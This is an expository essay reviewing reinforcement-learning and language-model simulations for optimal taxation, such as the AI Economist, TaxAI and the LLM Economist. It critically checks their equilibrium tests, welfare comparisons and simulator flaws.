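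Another remedy is to make the tax an input to the followers' networks, so that they learn a response to every tax. This works only if training covers the whole range of taxes. Suppose the monopolist has learned to charge (1 + *t*)/2 for taxes up to 0.1, but charges 1 and sells nothing at higher taxes, which were rare in training. The government then does best with a tax of 0.1, which raises 0.045. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on an empty threat to sell nothing at higher taxes, which backward induction rules out but a learning program can produce by accident.

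### Workers, firms and a government that all learn

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues introduced the AI Economist, a simulation in which a government learned to set income taxes while a few workers learned to respond. Curry and colleagues added firms that set prices. Their model has 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government, and each round represents three months. Workers choose an employer, their hours and their purchases. Each firm makes a different good and chooses its wage and its price. Prices range from 0 to 2,500 in steps of 500. The government taxes wages and profits at rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

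All players act simultaneously each quarter. New taxes, prices and wages apply from the next quarter, and firms and workers can see the coming tax rates. Curry and colleagues call this "akin to, though not exactly corresponding to" a Stackelberg game. The government picks new rates every quarter, so the model is closer to the feedback solutions of dynamic games than to a tax announced once. A tax on profit takes the same share at every price, so within a quarter it gives a firm no reason to change its price. Taxes affect prices mainly by changing what workers earn and spend.

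Curry and colleagues use two definitions of social welfare. The first is the consumers' total utility after the government has paid out the tax revenue. The second adds the firms' profits, multiplied by 0.0025 to bring them to a comparable scale. With this weight, the government values money more in the firms' hands than in the consumers', unless goods are free. One more unit of a good adds at most 1 to a consumer's utility, and the lowest positive price is 500, so one unit of money buys at most 0.002 of utility. The published formula also uses profit before tax. If the program does the same, it counts the profit tax twice, once in the firms' profits and again in the transfers to workers.

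The training proceeds in stages:

1. Only the workers learn, at fixed prices and wages and without taxes. Their dislike of work starts low and gradually rises to its full level.
2. The simulator exposes the workers to an ever wider range of random prices and wages. Then the firms start to learn too.
3. The simulator widens the range of random tax rates in the same way, and the government starts to learn last.

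In some versions, an export market also buys a limited quantity of each good at any price above a minimum. A firm whose prices are too high for domestic consumers therefore still earns something and keeps learning. But foreign demand does not fall as the price rises, so a firm that sells only to the export market should charge the highest price allowed.

Once the firms start to learn, they raise prices and cut wages, which hurts consumers. Curry and colleagues report that the best learned tax policy achieves almost 15% more welfare than the best fixed rate. Their other figures do not quite match this. Welfare ranged from 3,000 to 4,000 across the learned solutions and was 3,160 under the best fixed rate. The learned policies therefore did between 5% worse and 27% better than the best fixed rate. The fixed rates tested ran from 20% to 80%, so the comparison did not include having no tax. Without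 the export market, most runs ended with very low wages and hardly any work or production. One run did much better, which suggests that good equilibria exist but are hard to learn.

To check for an equilibrium, Curry and colleagues held two of the three types of player fixed and trained the remaining type further. Over ten random seeds, consumers gained less than an extra 3% of what they had gained during the original training, firms less than 10% and the government less than 1%. Most runs stayed well below these limits. The measured gains are lower bounds on what a player could gain, because a better search might find more. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, mistakenly calls them upper bounds. Prices could also be far from equilibrium. In the running example, a monopolist that gives up to 10% of its untaxed profit could be charging anything between 0.34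 and 0.66.

The check also treats each type as one player, since all ten firms share a network. This can mislead, as Koh's two competing firms show, with a unit cost of 1 and an equilibrium price of 2. If both charged 3.50, they would maximise their joint profit, so no joint change could raise it. Yet either firm could earn 56% more by cutting its own price to 2.56. At the equilibrium price, both could earn 56% more by moving to 3.50 together. A test of joint changes would therefore accept the cartel price and reject the equilibrium price. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that a best response for a type may not be one for its members, and when they retrained the consumers, the consumers' average utility sometimes fell.

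### The four-fold gain over the Saez formula

Several later studies compare learned taxes with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at an income *z*:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here *G* is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than *z*, α describes how incomes are spread around *z*, and *e* is the elasticity of income with respect to the share people keep. With *G* = 0.5 and α = 2, the best rate is 50% if the elasticity is 0.25 and 20% if it is 1.

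*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for such comparisons, with up to 10,000 households, parameters based on real data, and one representative firm whose price is fixed at 1. *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this simulator to test an algorithm called Stackelberg mean-field reinforcement learning. The algorithm works with the distribution of households' circumstances and choices, because tracking every interaction between a thousand households would take too much computation. It holds the government's rule fixed while it updates the households' shared network several times, with the tax as one of that network's inputs. It then updates the government's network given the households' responses, and repeats both steps.

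The table shows the main results with 100 households. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same income.

| Tax policy | GDP per head (trillions) | Total household utility | Gini index of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the mean-field algorithm | 9.59 | 96.9 | 0.52 |
| Saez formula | 2.34 | 73.8 | 0.21 |
| US federal tax | 0.49 | 94.2 | 0.40 |

GDP per head is four times as high under the learned policy as under the Saez formula, and 17 times as high with 1,000 households. But the learned government maximises GDP, while the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, so comparing them by GDP favours the learned policy. Total household utility is 31% higher under the learned policy than under the Saez formula, and only 3% higher than under the US federal tax. The government in TaxAI can also tax wealth and choose public spending, whereas the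 formula covers only the income tax. Mi and colleagues applied the formula with a single estimated elasticity of about 1.

The outputs are also unrealistic, even though the simulator uses real data. A GDP of 9.59 trillion per head is implausible, since even spread over all 300 simulated years it comes to about 32 billion a year for each household. Under the US federal tax, the simulated economy survived for about 290 years with 100 households but only one year with 1,000. The real US has far more households, and its economy has not collapsed under that tax.

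The results also depend heavily on how the households begin. Mi and colleagues compared their algorithm with independent learners, which don't use the leader-follower order or the mean-field shortcut. With 100 households and no preparation, the independent learners reached a GDP per head of only 121,000, and the mean-field algorithm reached nearly 80 million times as much. When the households started by imitating behaviour in a 2022 US survey, the independent learners reached 7.4 trillion and the mean-field algorithm 10.1 trillion, or 36% more. With the same start but 1,000 households, the mean-field algorithm still reached about 3.5 times as much as the independent learners.

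Mi and colleagues also measured exploitability, which is how much the government and the households could gain by switching to their best responses. With 100 households, it was 0.002 for their algorithm and 0.65 for the independent learners. As in Curry and colleagues' check, the reliability of these figures depends on how well the search finds the best responses. The algorithm's results varied little over five random seeds in these comparisons with other learning methods, but for the comparison with the Saez formula, they report averages over ten test runs without the spread.

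### Language models as workers and government

In the *LLM Economist*, Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, plays the government and each of 100 workers. Every worker has a short biography, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes or a teacher who supports them. Karten and colleagues drew the workers' skills from a distribution they fitted to incomes in a 2023 US census survey. Workers choose their hours, and their income is skill times hours. The government can change the rate in each tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points a year. The model's parameters never change, so the players learn only from the record of past results in their prompts.

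In the paper's experiments, the learned taxes improve welfare less than the Saez solutions do, although the abstract states the opposite. With seven tax brackets, the learned taxes raise welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while the schedule labelled "Saez" raises it by 114%. The Saez schedule also does better with three brackets. This is a weak test of the formula, however, because Karten and colleagues never used it by itself to find a good tax. Both Saez schedules start from the language model's own solution, and in the seven-bracket case they just tried changes to that solution and kept the best.

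Part of the 93% may have little to do with income or work. In the seven-bracket version, workers also lose utility when the language model judges them dissatisfied with their taxes. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a mismatch in one bracket halves a worker's utility. Satisfying such a worker would double their utility even if their income and hours stayed the same.

The survey data determine how skills differ, but the language model determines how people respond to taxes, and that response matters most for the best rate. The results also depend on which model is used, with Llama reaching 90% of the highest attainable welfare and OpenAI's GPT-4o reaching 98%. Workers who have stopped changing their hours may still not have found the best ones. This would be easy to check in the three-bracket version, where utility has an explicit formula and a program could try every number of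 hours from 0 to 100.

### Newer work and the missing firms

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models several governments that compete for capital. Each government keeps its taxes fixed for several steps while its households adapt, and the training introduces competition gradually. With two governments, average GDP was 4.1% higher than under independent learning, and the Gini index of income was 5.0% lower. These results only compare the method with another learning method, so they do not show how close the governments are to an equilibrium.

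Capital in this model moves by a fixed rule instead of by its owners' choices. A region loses capital in proportion to its existing stock and to how far its tax exceeds the average tax. If that average is a simple mean, the rule can create capital from nothing. Suppose one region has 100 units and a tax of 30%, another has 200 units and a tax of 10%, and the factor of proportionality is 0.5. The first region loses 5 units and the second gains 10, so total capital rises by 5. Governments that learn by trial and error could exploit this flaw, and the result would look like economic growth.

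Only one of these tax models has firms that choose their own prices:

| Model | Learning followers | Prices of goods | Government's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Workers | No price-setting firms | Weighted utility, or equality times productivity |
| Curry and colleagues | 100 worker-consumers and 10 firms | Firms choose them | Consumers' utility, with or without weighted profit |
| Mi and colleagues, using TaxAI | 100 or 1,000 households | Fixed at 1 | GDP |
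| Karten and colleagues | 100 workers | No firms | Utility divided by income |
| Guo and colleagues | Households in competing regions | Firms make no strategic choices | Output and equality |

The models with only households can show how taxes affect work and saving, but not how much of a tax firms would pass on to customers. Rawat also describes a 2024 model by Brusatin and colleagues in which some of the 100 consumer-goods firms learn to set prices and quantities. Firms that learned separately settled into different strategies and gained market power, but the model had no government that learned to set taxes.

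### How far to trust a learned tax

Rawat tested two common learning algorithms on a problem with a known solution, in which a single household decides how much to consume and save. A conventional solver needed 14 seconds. One learning algorithm came within 0.1% of the solver's result after 33 seconds of training per run. The other took almost ten minutes per run and fell 1.5% short, with more variation across ten random seeds. Learning is therefore most useful for problems that conventional methods cannot solve, but those problems have no known solution to check its results against.

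According to Rawat, "convergence" in this literature usually means that training has stopped changing the players' behaviour, and rarely that they have provably reached an equilibrium. Staged training works in practice but has little theory behind it. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the stages may also steer the players towards one of several equilibria. Rawat adds that the studies do not test whether other starting points would lead to different results.

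Researchers can still test a method on a small market first. With the monopolist from the running example and a government that maximizes revenue, the method should find a tax of 0.5 and a price of 0.75. In the large model, they can then freeze the learned tax and all players except one firm, and retrain that firm from several starting points. They should repeat this at higher and lower taxes, since the government may have rejected those taxes because the firm responded badly to them.
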